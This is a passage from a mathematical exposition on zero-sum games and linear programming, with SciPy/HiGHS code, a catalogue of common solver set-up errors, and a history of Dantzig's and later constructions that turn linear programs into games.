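For a 2 by 2 matrix, the adjugate swaps the two entries on the main diagonal and changes the signs of the other two. The original losses give

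$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \operatorname{adj}(B) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ -5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \frac{-14}{-10} = \frac75 .$$

Replacing 5 and 3 with $L_1$ and $L_2$ in the same calculation gives the formula used earlier for the value of the two-target game.

If the entries of the table are whole numbers, so are those of the adjugate, and every probability is a whole number divided by the absolute value of the denominator, here 10. Hansen and colleagues use this to limit how small the probabilities need to be. In an $n$ by $n$ game with entries −1, 0 and 1, there is always an optimal strategy with no positive probability below $1/(n+1)^{(n+1)/2}$. This bound is $\tfrac1{16}$ for a 3 by 3 table, but about 1 in 534,000 for a 10 by 10 one. They also construct games in which some probabilities must be tiny. Rounding such a probability to zero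 lowers the guarantee only slightly, though the strategy is no longer exactly optimal.

### Finding the right block

The theorem guarantees that a suitable block exists, but most are not suitable. If we used the whole shifted table, we would be assuming that each player makes all three of the opponent's actions equally good. The formula would then give a shifted value of $\tfrac{35}{11}$ and defender's probabilities of $\tfrac7{11}$, $\tfrac5{11}$ and $-\tfrac1{11}$. A probability cannot be negative, so this block is not suitable. The attacker's probabilities would be $\tfrac2{11}$, $\tfrac3{11}$ and $\tfrac6{11}$, which is a valid strategy but guarantees only $\tfrac{13}{11}$ in the original game instead of $\tfrac75$.

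Non-negative probabilities are not enough either, because the strategies must also hold up against the actions outside the block. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games*, make this check in a 3 by 3 game in which the row player maximises:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Restricting the game to rows 2 and 3 and columns 1 and 3 gives the strategies $(0, \tfrac35, \tfrac25)$ for the row player and $(\tfrac25, 0, \tfrac35)$ for the column player. The value is $\tfrac65$. Against these strategies, column 2 would give the row player $\tfrac75$ and row 1 would give only 1, so neither player gains by switching to the unused action.

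A 3 by 3 table has 19 square blocks, counting single entries, and a 10 by 10 table has 184,755. Trying every block soon becomes impractical as tables grow, while the simplex method needs to visit only a few corners in most games. But it stops at one optimal solution, and there may be others. Shapley works through a 4 by 4 game with value $\tfrac32$ in which one player has four optimal strategies that are not mixtures of other optimal strategies and the opponent has two, making eight basic pairs.

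The three-target game has only one solution. Target 3 has slack for both players, so complementary slackness excludes it from every optimal strategy, and only the 2 by 2 game $B$ remains. According to Hansen and colleagues, if the formulas for an invertible square table produce only positive probabilities, the resulting strategies are the only optimal ones. All four probabilities here are positive, so no other strategy guarantees either player $\tfrac75$.

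## Solving the programs with software and catching errors

Larger tables require a computer. Software can solve the defender's problem in its original form, before the division by $v$. This program, which we call the free-value program, minimises $v$ subject to $A'y \le v\mathbf 1$, $\mathbf 1'y = 1$ and $y \ge 0$, where $v$ may have either sign.

The code below uses `linprog`, the linear programming function in SciPy, a free Python library. By default, it passes the program to HiGHS, an open-source solver. The function minimises a linear objective subject to "at most" inequalities, equations, and lower and upper bounds on each variable. We maximise by reversing the signs in the objective, and enter an "at least" inequality by multiplying both sides by −1.

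### The free-value program in code

For the three-target game, the unknowns are the three probabilities followed by $v$:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linprog

A = np.array([[-1, 3, 1], [5, -1, 1], [5, 3, -1]])
m, n = A.shape

res = linprog(
    c=np.append(np.zeros(m), 1),
    A_ub=np.hstack([A.T, -np.ones((n, 1))]),
    b_ub=np.zeros(n),
    A_eq=[np.append(np.ones(m), 0)],
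    b_eq=[1],
    bounds=[(0, None)] * m + [(None, None)],
    method="highs",
)
y, V = res.x[:m], res.fun
w = -res.ineqlin.marginals
```

This gives $y = (0.6, 0.4, 0)$, $w = (0.4, 0.6, 0)$ and $V = 1.4$, the solution found by hand. The pair `(None, None)` at the end of `bounds` makes $v$ free.

The last line gets the attacker's strategy without solving a second program. SciPy's *linprog(method='highs')* defines a marginal as the rate at which the optimum changes as the right-hand side of a constraint increases. Raising the right-hand side for column $j$ loosens the constraint and lowers $v$ at the rate $w_j$, so the marginal is $-w_j$.

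Other solvers report the opponent's probabilities with different signs. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation*, a chapter from the software company LINDO, solves a game in which one player, Blue, pays the other, Gold. Blue's program minimises, as ours does, but LINDO's output lists Gold's probabilities (0, 0.35 and 0.65) with positive signs. With any solver, the probabilities should be non-negative and sum to one after any change of sign.

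### The normalised program in code

The normalised program needs a shift, but its only constraints are the $n$ inequalities and the default lower bounds of zero:

```python
k = 1 - A.min()
res = linprog(
    c=-np.ones(m),
    A_ub=(A + k).T,
    b_ub=np.ones(n),
    method="highs",
)
s = -res.fun
y, V = res.x / s, 1 / s - k
w = -res.ineqlin.marginals / s

gap = (A.T @ y).max() - (A @ w).min()
```

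Here `s` is the optimal sum, $\tfrac5{17}$. The last line calculates the gap from the original losses and works for either program.

The free-value program is usually the better choice for software. It needs no shift and returns the probabilities and the value directly, which leaves fewer steps to get wrong. It has one more unknown and one more constraint than the normalised program, but this makes little difference to a solver.

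The defender's normalised program has a ready starting point, $\tilde y = 0$, which saves work by hand but matters less here because HiGHS finds its own. According to HiGHS's *Solvers*, its default simplex method is the dual simplex method, which starts from a tableau with no negative entries in the objective row and removes negative entries from the right side. The attacker's normalised program has a ready starting point for this method, $\tilde w = 0$, which breaks every inequality but gives an objective row with no negative entries because every weight has a positive coefficient in the objective.

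The normalised program is still better for hand calculation and for routines that accept only inequalities and non-negative variables. It is also convenient when the table needs no shift.

### Common errors

SciPy recommends checking the status code before using the rest of the result. Status 0 means success, 2 means the program appears infeasible, and 3 means it appears unbounded. But many mistakes still produce status 0. The following table gives the symptoms for the three-target game.

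| Error | Program | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Objective not negated to maximise | Defender's normalised | Status 0, all weights zero |
| "At least" entered as "at most" | Attacker's normalised | Status 0, all weights zero |
| "At most" entered as "at least" | Defender's, either form | Status 3 |
| Shift forgotten | Normalised | None here, because $V > 0$ |
| Value not shifted back | Normalised | Correct strategies, but a value of 3.4 |
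| Shift subtracted before scaling | Normalised | Probabilities sum to $\tfrac7{17}$ |
| $A$ used in place of $A'$ | Defender's, either form | Status 0, wrong strategy, value 1 |
| $v$ left with a lower bound of zero | Free-value | None here, because $V > 0$ |

A forgotten shift or a lower bound of zero on $v$ is easy to miss because the code can still pass every test on games with positive values. If a game's value is zero or negative, one of the unshifted programs is unbounded and the other is infeasible. Calculating `k` from the table on every run, as the code above does, prevents this failure.

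If the inequality in the defender's free-value program is reversed to $A'y \ge v\mathbf 1$, then the value $v$ can fall without limit and the solver reports an unbounded program. If $v$ is also mistakenly given a lower bound of zero, the solver stops at $v = 0$ and reports success, so neither mistake is apparent. The strategy it returns may guarantee very little.

### A transposed matrix

If the table is not square, using $A$ where the program needs $A'$ normally causes an error because the dimensions do not match. If the table is square, the solver returns the solution to a different game. In the three-target game, it returns the strategy of always protecting target 3, with a value of 1. That strategy's true security level is 5, because an attacker can strike target 1.

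Checking the value alone may not catch a transposed payoff matrix. In a two by two game without a pure saddle point, transposing the matrix leaves the value unchanged but swaps the two players' strategies. For the game with rows (1, 4) and (3, 2), the software would return the correct value of $\tfrac52$ but give the defender $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ instead of $(\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$.

The gap test catches this as long as it uses the correct table. In the three-target game the gap would be at least 4. But if the whole table was entered the wrong way round, the test would use the wrong table too, and the gap would be zero. Checking one entry that differs from its mirror image catches this error. If the defender protects target 1 and the attacker strikes target 2, the defender loses 3, so `A[0, 1]` must be 3, not 5.

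### A value that cannot go negative

SciPy gives every variable a lower bound of zero unless the user specifies otherwise. This is right for probabilities but wrong for $v$. To see the effect, subtract 3 from every loss in the three-target game:

| | Strike 1 | Strike 2 | Strike 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect 1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Protect 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Protect 3 | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The optimal strategies are the same as before, and the value is $\tfrac75 - 3 = -\tfrac85$. Now suppose we leave out the `bounds` argument, so that $v \ge 0$.

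Always protecting target 1 gives losses of −4, 0 and −2. None is positive, so this strategy is feasible with $v = 0$, the lowest value $v$ can take. The solver can therefore return it with status 0, although it guarantees the defender only 0 instead of an average gain of $\tfrac85$. Every strategy that protects target 1 at least a third of the time is feasible with $v = 0$. The correct strategy is one of them, but they are all equally optimal in this program.

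If the value variable in the attacker's free-value program is mistakenly restricted to be nonnegative, the program requires a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least zero. No such strategy exists when the game's value is negative, so the solver reports that the program is infeasible (status 2). A correct free-value program always has feasible points, so this status indicates a mistake in the set-up, and the bounds are the first thing to check.

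The error also shows up in the marginals of the defender's program. With $v$ free, they give the attacker's probabilities, which sum to one. With $v \ge 0$, the dual program requires only that they sum to at most one, and in this game they are all zero.

Published examples contain the same omission. The text of *Zero-Sum Games* leaves the value free, but its call to `linprog` passes no bounds, so the value is restricted to be non-negative by default. The answer is still correct because the game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, has value zero. If every payoff to the maximising player were 1 lower, the same call would report the program as infeasible. LINDO also doesn't declare the value free, and its modelling language has the same default. Its answer is correct because the value of its game is 0.2, in millions of dollars. Subtracting 1 from every payment would make the value −0.8, which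 that program could not return.

### How precise the answer is

Solvers calculate with rounded numbers and accept small violations of the constraints. According to HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality*, the solver's tolerances are all $10^{-7}$ by default. How much an error of this size matters in the game depends on the program and the shift.

In the normalised program, $V = 1/s - k$, where $s$ is the optimal sum. The derivative of $1/s$ is $-1/s^2$, and $1/s = V + k$. If the solver's sum is wrong by a small amount $\delta$, the value is therefore wrong by about

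$$(V+k)^2\,\delta .$$

Suppose instead that the defender's weighted total for some column is $1 + \varepsilon$ when it should be at most 1. Converting the weights to probabilities multiplies the total by about $V + k$, so the expected loss exceeds the intended ceiling by about $(V+k)\,\varepsilon$. For the three-target game, errors of $10^{-7}$ have these effects:

| | $k = 2$ | $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
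|---|---|---|
| $V + k$ | 3.4 | 1,000,001.4 |
| Optimal sum | 0.294 | 0.000001 |
| Error in the value from $\delta = 10^{-7}$ | 0.0000012 | about 100,000 |
| Excess loss from $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$ | 0.00000034 | 0.1 |

With the larger shift, an error of $10^{-7}$ is a tenth of the optimal sum. *Numerical considerations*, in the HiGHS documentation, explains that most HiGHS solvers stop based on absolute tolerances, which do not shrink with the unknowns.

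A solver that reaches the right corner usually calculates it much more accurately than the tolerance requires. The greater danger is that it stops at the wrong corner, because an attacker's weight of $-10^{-7}$ is close enough to zero to pass the solver's test for optimality. With $k = 2$, that weight corresponds to a negligible negative probability, but with $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ it corresponds to a probability of $-0.1$.

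The free-value program does not magnify errors like this. If a constraint is violated by $\varepsilon$, the expected loss exceeds the reported value by $\varepsilon$. The units still matter, however. If the losses are around ten billion dollars and the table lists them in single dollars, ordinary double-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of about $10^{-6}$, ten times the tolerance. According to HiGHS, a solver may fail on very large values because it cannot reach the required accuracy. HiGHS also treats matrix entries of $10^{-9}$ or less as zero by default, according to its *List of options*, so a table of very small accident probabilities could lose entries. Multiplying every entry by a suitable positive constant avoids both problems.

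Solvers may apply different standards to the same program. *Tolerances and numerical issues*, in the manual for the modelling language JuMP, notes that some solvers use absolute tolerances, some use relative ones, and some use a mixture.

It is therefore best to measure the error in the final strategies directly. After setting any tiny negative probabilities to zero and dividing each strategy by its sum, we can calculate the gap from the original table. Neither player's guarantee falls short of the best possible by more than this gap, whatever tolerances the solver used. For small games, exact arithmetic is another option. In *Zero-Sum Games*, the free package Gambit returns one player's strategy as the fractions $\tfrac25$, $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac25$, whereas SciPy returns decimals.

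### Very small probabilities

Some games have optimal probabilities smaller than the solver's tolerance. Hansen and colleagues measure how small a strategy's probabilities are by its patience, which is $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest positive probability. This is the average number of draws until the least likely action with positive probability comes up.

For an $n$ by $n$ game whose entries are all 0 or 1, they prove that some optimal strategy has patience at most

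$$\frac{(n+2)^{(n+2)/2}}{2^{n+1}} .$$

This is 1,458 for a 10 by 10 table and about 279 million for a 20 by 20 one, where the bound no longer rules out that a player may need probabilities below $10^{-7}$. For large tables, the bound is fairly close to the true maximum. When $n$ is a power of two, Hansen and colleagues construct a game of this kind in which one player needs a patience greater than $n^{n/2}/2^{n(1+o(1))}$, where $o(1)$ is a term that tends to zero as $n$ grows.

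If a solver rounds such a probability $p$ to zero and we rescale the others, each expected loss changes by at most $p$ times the difference between the largest and smallest entries in the table. With entries from −1 to 5 and $p = 10^{-7}$, the change is at most 0.0000006.

A player who accepts a slightly worse guarantee can avoid tiny probabilities. Hansen and colleagues cite a result by Lipton and Young for games with entries between 0 and 1. Each player has a strategy within $\epsilon$ of optimal that picks uniformly at random from a list of about $\ln n/\epsilon^2$ actions, with repetitions allowed. For a 20 by 20 table and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the list has about 300 places, so every action the player uses has a probability of at least about $\tfrac1{300}$.

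### Several optimal strategies

Two solvers can return different strategies for the same game and both be right. Suppose that a guard at target 1 in the original three-target game is useless, so that a strike there always costs 5:

| | Strike 1 | Strike 2 | Strike 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Protect 2 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Protect 3 | 5 | 3 | −1 |

The attacker can guarantee 5 by striking target 1, and the defender never loses more than 5. Every defender strategy is therefore optimal, including always guarding target 1, where a guard does not reduce the loss.

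The optimal solution returned can depend on the solver's method. The simplex method stops at a corner, and which corner it reaches can depend on its choice of pivots and the order of the rows. An interior-point method moves through the interior of the feasible region. In HiGHS, a step called crossover then moves the result to a corner, but SciPy's older interior-point method does not generally return a corner, according to SciPy's documentation. For the table above, such a method could return a mixture of all three rows. We should therefore compare two solvers' answers by their security levels, not their probabilities.

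In a hand calculation, the final tableau may show whether the solution is unique. It is unique if every variable outside the basis has a positive entry in the objective row, as in the original three-target game. A zero for one of these variables suggests a second solution but does not prove that one exists, because bringing that variable into the basis may leave the solution unchanged.

With software, we can search the set of optimal strategies directly. Once we know $V$, this set consists of all $y$ that satisfy

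$$A'y \le V\mathbf 1,\qquad \mathbf 1'y = 1,\qquad y \ge 0 .$$

We can test whether the optimal strategy is unique by giving each row a random coefficient $r_i$ from a continuous distribution, then minimising and maximising $r_1y_1 + \dots + r_my_m$ over the set of optimal strategies. The two results are equal if there is only one optimal strategy, and differ with probability one if there are more. In practice, the difference should be clearly larger than the solver's tolerance before we conclude that there is more than one.

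The same constraints let us choose the optimal strategy that is best by some second criterion. For example, the defender might want the lowest average loss if the attacker turns out to strike at random:

```python
res2 = linprog(
    c=A.sum(axis=1) / n,
    A_ub=A.T,
    b_ub=np.full(n, V + 1e-6),
    A_eq=np.ones((1, m)),
    b_eq=[1],
    method="highs",
)
```

The default bounds are correct this time because every unknown is a probability. The extra $10^{-6}$ allows for rounding in $V$, which could otherwise leave no feasible strategy. It weakens the guarantee by at most $10^{-6}$, apart from the solver's own tolerance.

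When a guard at target 1 is useless, the solution to this program is to always protect target 2, for an average loss of $\tfrac53$. Always guarding target 1 would give an average loss of 3. A defender who thinks the attacker may be unable to reach target 1, but will otherwise choose well, should minimise the larger of the expected losses from strikes on targets 2 and 3. The best strategy is then $(0, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, which holds both losses to $\tfrac13$. Both this strategy and always protecting target 2 keep the original guarantee of 5, so neither raises the worst-case expected loss if the attacker can strike target 1.

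## Turning a linear program back into a game

We can also build a game from a linear program's numbers and recover the program's solution from the players' optimal strategies. For some programs, this takes only a rescaling. In 1951, Dantzig published a construction for linear programs in general, but it left one case unresolved, and the fixes for it are much more recent.

Write the program and its dual as

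$$\text{maximise } c'x \;\text{ subject to }\; Mx \le b,\; x \ge 0, \qquad \text{minimise } b'u \;\text{ subject to }\; M'u \ge c,\; u \ge 0 .$$

In this section the row player maximises and the column player minimises, so that $M$ keeps its usual orientation.

### Rescaling a program with positive data

Suppose that every entry of $b$ and $c$ is positive. Divide constraint $i$ by $b_i$, and replace each unknown $x_j$ with $\xi_j = c_jx_j$. The program becomes

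$$\text{maximise } \sum_j \xi_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j \frac{m_{ij}}{b_ic_j}\,\xi_j \le 1 \text{ for every } i, \quad \xi \ge 0 .$$

This is the minimising player's standard program for the game with entries $m_{ij}/(b_ic_j)$. If that game has a positive value $V$, the program's optimum is $1/V$. The column player's optimal strategy $q$ and the row player's optimal strategy $p$ give the solutions of the program and its dual:

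$$x_j = \frac{q_j}{V c_j}, \qquad u_i = \frac{p_i}{V b_i} .$$

For example, a workshop makes two products, with profits of 2 and 3 per unit. It has 4 hours of labour and 6 kilograms of material. A unit of either product takes one hour, and the two products take 1 and 3 kilograms of material. The workshop's problem is to

$$\text{maximise } 2x_1 + 3x_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1 + x_2 \le 4,\quad x_1 + 3x_2 \le 6,\quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0 .$$

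The game is

| | Product 1 | Product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Material | 1/12 | 1/6 |

If the column player chooses the products with probabilities $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, the expected payment is $\tfrac19$ in both rows. The table is symmetric about its diagonal, so the same probabilities guarantee the row player $\tfrac19$. The value of the game is therefore $\tfrac19$, and the optimum of the linear program is 9. The formulas give $x = (3, 1)$, which uses all the labour and material. They also give $u = (\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$, for which the dual objective is $4\cdot\tfrac32 + 6\cdot\tfrac12 = 9$.

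Adler and colleagues interpret each entry as the share of a resource that a product uses per unit of profit. One unit of product 1 takes a quarter of the labour and earns 2, so it uses an eighth of the labour per unit of profit. The column player looks for a mix of products that uses little of every resource, and the row player looks for the scarce resource. The best mix uses a ninth of each resource per unit of profit, so the whole stock earns 9. The probabilities $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$ are the two products' shares of the profit, 6 and 3 out of 9.

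Strategies that are not optimal also correspond to feasible solutions. If the column player chooses each product half the time, the larger of the two expected payments is $\tfrac18$. This strategy corresponds to the feasible plan $(2, \tfrac43)$, which earns 8.

### Dantzig's visit to von Neumann

The idea that every linear program might correspond to a game goes back to Dantzig's meeting with von Neumann in Princeton on 3 October 1947. Dantzig wanted advice on solving planning problems for the US Air Force. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalls that he began by describing the problem in detail, until von Neumann told him to get to the point. Annoyed, Dantzig put the geometric and algebraic versions on the blackboard in under a minute. Von Neumann said "Oh that!" and lectured for an hour and a half on the theory of linear programs.

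Dantzig was astonished, because he had searched the literature and found nothing. Von Neumann explained that he had recently finished a book on games with Oskar Morgenstern, and that he was conjecturing that the two problems were equivalent and carrying the results across. This was how Dantzig first heard of duality and the Lemma of Farkas. He wrote up his own proof of duality in a report dated 5 January 1948 but never published it because he regarded the result as von Neumann's.

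### Dantzig's game

Dantzig's 1951 construction is meant for any linear program, whatever the signs of its numbers. With the signs arranged as von Stengel arranges them, the row player's gains are

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & M & -b \\ -M' & 0 & c \\ b' & -c' & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the program has $m$ constraints and $n$ variables, this table has $m+n+1$ rows and as many columns. Since $B = -B'$, the game is symmetric and its value is zero. A strategy is a list $z = (p, q, t)$ with a probability for each constraint, a probability for each variable, and one last probability $t$. If $z$ is optimal for the column player, no row gives the row player more than zero, so

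$$Mq \le tb, \qquad M'p \ge tc, \qquad b'p \le c'q .$$

Suppose $t$ is positive, and let $x = q/t$ and $u = p/t$. Dividing the three inequalities by $t$ gives $Mx \le b$, $M'u \ge c$ and $b'u \le c'x$. The first two show that $x$ and $u$ are feasible. By weak duality $c'x$ cannot exceed $b'u$, so the two values are equal and $x$ and $u$ are optimal.

For the workshop, the table is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 & -6 \\ -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & -3 & 0 & 0 & 3 \\ 4 & 6 & -2 & -3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = \left(\tfrac3{14}, \tfrac1{14}, \tfrac37, \tfrac17, \tfrac17\right).$$

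Every row gives exactly zero against $z$. Dividing by the last probability, $\tfrac17$, gives $u = (\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$ and $x = (3, 1)$ again.

An optimal strategy can also show that the program has no optimum. If $b'p < c'q$, then $t = 0$, because a positive $t$ would contradict weak duality. The other inequalities become $Mq \le 0$ and $M'p \ge 0$, and either $c'q$ is positive or $b'p$ is negative. In the first case, adding multiples of $q$ to any feasible $x$ raises the objective without limit, so the dual is infeasible. In the second case, the same argument with $p$ shows that the original program is infeasible.

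### When the last probability is zero

In the remaining case, $t = 0$ and $b'p = c'q$, and the strategy yields neither a solution nor a proof that there is none. One of von Stengel's examples maximises $x_2$ subject to $x_2 \le 1$, with another variable $x_1 \ge 0$ that appears in neither the objective nor the constraint. The row and column for $x_1$ in Dantzig's game contain only zeros, so always playing $x_1$ is an optimal strategy, with $t = 0$.

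If we change the constraint to $x_2 \le -1$, the program is infeasible, because no non-negative $x_2$ satisfies it. The row and column for $x_1$ are still all zeros, and always playing $x_1$ is still optimal. The same strategy therefore solves the games of both the infeasible program and the program with optimum 1, so we cannot use it to determine which program we have.

The first game has another optimal strategy, $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, which gives the right answer, $x_2 = u = 1$. But a method for solving games need only return one optimal strategy, which may be the useless one. Changing the numbers slightly to avoid the problem can make the program unbounded, as happens here if the objective becomes $\varepsilon x_1 + x_2$ for any positive $\varepsilon$.

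Dantzig pointed out this case in 1951 and again in his 1963 book, as Adler (2013) notes in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*. Many later authors still treated the equivalence as settled.

Adler and colleagues prove that the gap causes no problem when $b$ and $c$ are positive. Suppose $t = 0$. If $q$ were zero, some entry of $p$ would be positive, so $b'p$ would be positive and $c'q$ would be zero, which contradicts $b'p \le c'q$. Therefore $q$ is not zero, $c'q$ is positive and $Mq \le 0$, so the program is unbounded.

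### An assumption that contains the theorem

The missing case also undermines the attempt to prove strong duality from the minimax theorem. The minimax theorem guarantees that Dantzig's game has an optimal strategy, but not that it has an informative one. The usual way round this is to assume that some optimal strategy always satisfies

$$t + c'q - b'p > 0 ,$$

so that either $t$ is positive or the last inequality is strict. The assumption is true. Von Stengel's objection is that it already contains the theorem to be proved.

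To see this, take any system $Mx \le b$ with $x \ge 0$ and form Dantzig's game with $c = 0$. The assumption supplies non-negative $p$, $q$ and $t$ with

$$Mq \le tb, \qquad M'p \ge 0, \qquad t - b'p > 0 .$$

If $t$ is positive, $q/t$ solves the system. If $t$ is zero, then $b'p$ is negative, and the multipliers $p$ prove that the system has no solution. This result is exactly the Lemma of Farkas, which proves strong duality directly, so the minimax theorem adds nothing to the proof.

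Von Stengel identifies the assumption with Tucker's Lemma. He notes that the 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa states the lemma for this game without proof. Other authors prove it from a version of the Lemma of Farkas, but Adler calls that argument a tautology.

### Forcing an informative strategy

One remedy is to keep the last probability, $t$, away from zero. In *Matrix Games, Linear Programming, and Linear Approximation*, Vaserstein (2006) takes a table of rational entries and calculates a positive bound from its size and entries. If any optimal strategy has positive $t$, then some optimal strategy has $t$ at least as large as this bound. He then adds a small multiple of the last column to every other column, so that the player can no longer avoid the last column. If the modified game still has value zero, its solution gives an optimal strategy with positive $t$. Otherwise the linear program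 has no optimum.

Adler first rewrites the program and its dual as a single system of equations in non-negative unknowns. For such a system, the corresponding version of Dantzig's game is uninformative only if it produces a direction in which a solution could move forever without breaking any equation. Adler rules out such directions by capping the sum of the unknowns. The cap must be large enough to keep at least one solution, if any exist, and he shows that $m(\sqrt m\,\theta)^m + 1$ is enough for $m$ equations with whole-number entries of absolute value at most $\theta$. With ten equations and entries up to 10, this cap is about $10^{16}$.

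Adler's second method needs no cap but may have to solve several games. If a game yields only a direction, the method drops the sign restriction on every unknown that is positive in that direction. This is safe because adding a large enough multiple of the direction makes those unknowns non-negative again. The method then eliminates them from the equations and solves the game for the smaller system. It repeats this at most once for each original unknown. In von Stengel's example, the same idea would remove $x_1$ and leave the problem of maximising $x_2$ subject to $x_2 \le 1$. Dantzig's game for that problem is rock-paper-scissors, whose only optimal strategy plays each action with probability $\tfrac13$, so $t = \tfrac13$.

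Brooks and Reny (2023), in *A canonical game*, object that Adler's single game cannot be used to prove strong duality, because the proof for that game relies on strong duality. The objection does not apply to the repeated method, which proves Farkas's lemma along the way, but Brooks and Reny wanted one game that would both solve the program and prove strong duality.

In their game, the column player proposes solutions to both programs and the row player looks for a mistake. The column player's probabilities $(q, p, t)$ stand for the proposal $x = \alpha q$ and $u = \alpha p$, where $\alpha$ is a large constant. The row player picks one inequality and receives the amount by which the proposal breaks it, which is an entry of

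$$c - M'u, \qquad Mx - b \qquad\text{or}\qquad b'u - c'x .$$

A negative amount means that the constraint has slack. If the value is zero, the column player's optimal proposal violates no constraint and therefore solves both programs. If the value is positive, the row player's optimal strategy proves that at least one program is infeasible and that neither has an optimum.

Now $t$ is only the probability left over from the proposal, so it no longer matters whether $t$ is zero. In von Stengel's example, always playing $x_1$ now means proposing $x = (\alpha, 0)$ and $u = 0$. The row player gains 1 by picking the dual constraint $u \ge 1$, so this useless strategy is no longer optimal.

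Von Stengel's own game keeps Dantzig's table and adds one row, $(1, \dots, 1, -R)$, where $R$ is a large number. If the value is still zero, an optimal strategy for the column player must satisfy

$$\mathbf 1'p + \mathbf 1'q \le Rt ,$$

which is impossible with $t = 0$. The two programs that shared a useless strategy now have different games. With $R = 3$, the game for $x_2 \le 1$ has value 0, and its optimal strategies include $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$. The game for $x_2 \le -1$ has value $\tfrac15$. The row player secures this by playing the row for the constraint with probability $\tfrac45$ and the new row with probability $\tfrac15$. The weight on the constraint is the multiplier that proves it impossible, since $x_2$ would have to be both non-negative and at most −1.

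The proof for this game does not use strong duality, so it completes Dantzig's attempted derivation of strong duality from the minimax theorem. Von Stengel also gives a shorter proof without the extra row. It simplifies Adler's elimination argument and proves Tucker's result from the minimax theorem, without assuming the Lemma of Farkas.

The constants can be inconveniently large. For the workshop, $R = 7$ is enough, but we know this only because we have already solved the program. Von Stengel's general formula gives 4,665,601. With an $R$ of that size, an infeasible program whose constraints each need a slack of 1 to become feasible would produce a game with a value of about 0.0000002, which is close to a typical solver's tolerance. These games have little use in everyday calculation, since people usually solve a game by turning it into a linear program.

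The equivalence weakens when the constraints are no longer linear inequalities. In a semidefinite program, the unknown is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and Elliott, Ickstadt and colleagues (2026) note that such a program and its dual can have different optimal values. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* (Dimou, 2023) studies a broad class that includes these programs. Strong duality still proves the minimax theorem for the corresponding games, but the converse can fail when the game has value zero, as Dimou shows with an example.

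### Hide-and-seek and negative entries

In Dantzig's game both players have the same task, and the value is zero whatever the program's optimum. The rescaled workshop game gives each player one of the two programs, and the optimum can be calculated from its value. By 1953 von Neumann had found a game of this kind for the assignment problem, which is to match people to jobs so as to maximize the total benefit. Dantzig points out that 70 people can be assigned to 70 jobs in more than $10^{100}$ ways.

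Von Neumann's game is a form of hide-and-seek. It is played on a table with a row for each person and a column for each job, where cell $(i,j)$ contains the benefit $\phi_{ij}$ of giving person $i$ job $j$. One player hides in a cell, and the other searches a whole row or column. If the search covers the hider's cell, the hider pays $1/\phi_{ij}$. For 70 people and 70 jobs, the seeker has 140 actions and the hider has 4,900.

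Take two people and two jobs, with these benefits:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 3 |

The best assignment gives person 1 the first job and person 2 the second, for a total of 7. The optimal hider uses only those two cells, with probabilities $\tfrac47$ and $\tfrac37$. Every search has expected payment $\tfrac17$, since $\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac37\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac17$. The seeker can guarantee the same amount by searching for person 1, person 2 and job 1 with probability $\tfrac27$ each and for job 2 with probability $\tfrac17$.

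The entries $m_{ij}/(b_ic_j)$ explain the reciprocal payments in von Neumann's game. In the assignment problem, each person and each job can be used once, so every $b_i$ is 1. The constraint coefficients $m_{ij}$ are 0 or 1, and the objective coefficients $c_j$ are the benefits. Each nonzero entry is therefore the reciprocal of a benefit, and rescaling produces exactly von Neumann's game.

Adler and colleagues extend this reduction to two much larger classes of programs in a paper accepted by *Games and Economic Behavior* in January 2026. In the first class, $b$ and $c$ must be positive, but $M$ may contain any numbers. A negative entry in $M$ can represent a by-product. Suppose product 2 is a labour-saving tool, and each unit creates an hour of labour instead of using one. The first constraint becomes $x_1 - x_2 \le 4$, and the game matrix's entry for labour and product 2 becomes $-\tfrac1{12}$.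 The value of the game falls to $\tfrac2{21}$, and the program's optimum rises to 10.5.

If product 2 also created 3 kilograms of material, both entries in its column would be negative. The column player could always choose that column and gain whichever row was played, so the value would be negative. The program would be unbounded because the workshop could make unlimited amounts of product 2.

In the second class, $M$ has no negative entries, but the entries of $b$ and $c$ may have any sign. A negative $b_i$ makes the program infeasible, because the left side of that constraint cannot be negative. If $b_i$ is zero, every variable with a positive coefficient in constraint $i$ must be zero. A variable with $c_j \le 0$ can be set to zero, since it uses resources without adding to the objective. If a variable with positive $c_j$ appears in no constraint, a feasible program is unbounded. If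 these checks neither solve the program nor show that it is infeasible or unbounded, the remaining variables and constraints have positive $c_j$ and $b_i$, and rescaling works as before.

Neither class needs a large constant such as $\alpha$ or $R$. But a program with negative entries in $M$ and a zero or negative entry in $b$ or $c$ can fall outside both classes. Adler and colleagues leave open whether such programs have a game in which the two players have separate roles, and suspect that finding one will take an idea other than rescaling.

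## Solving games too large to write out

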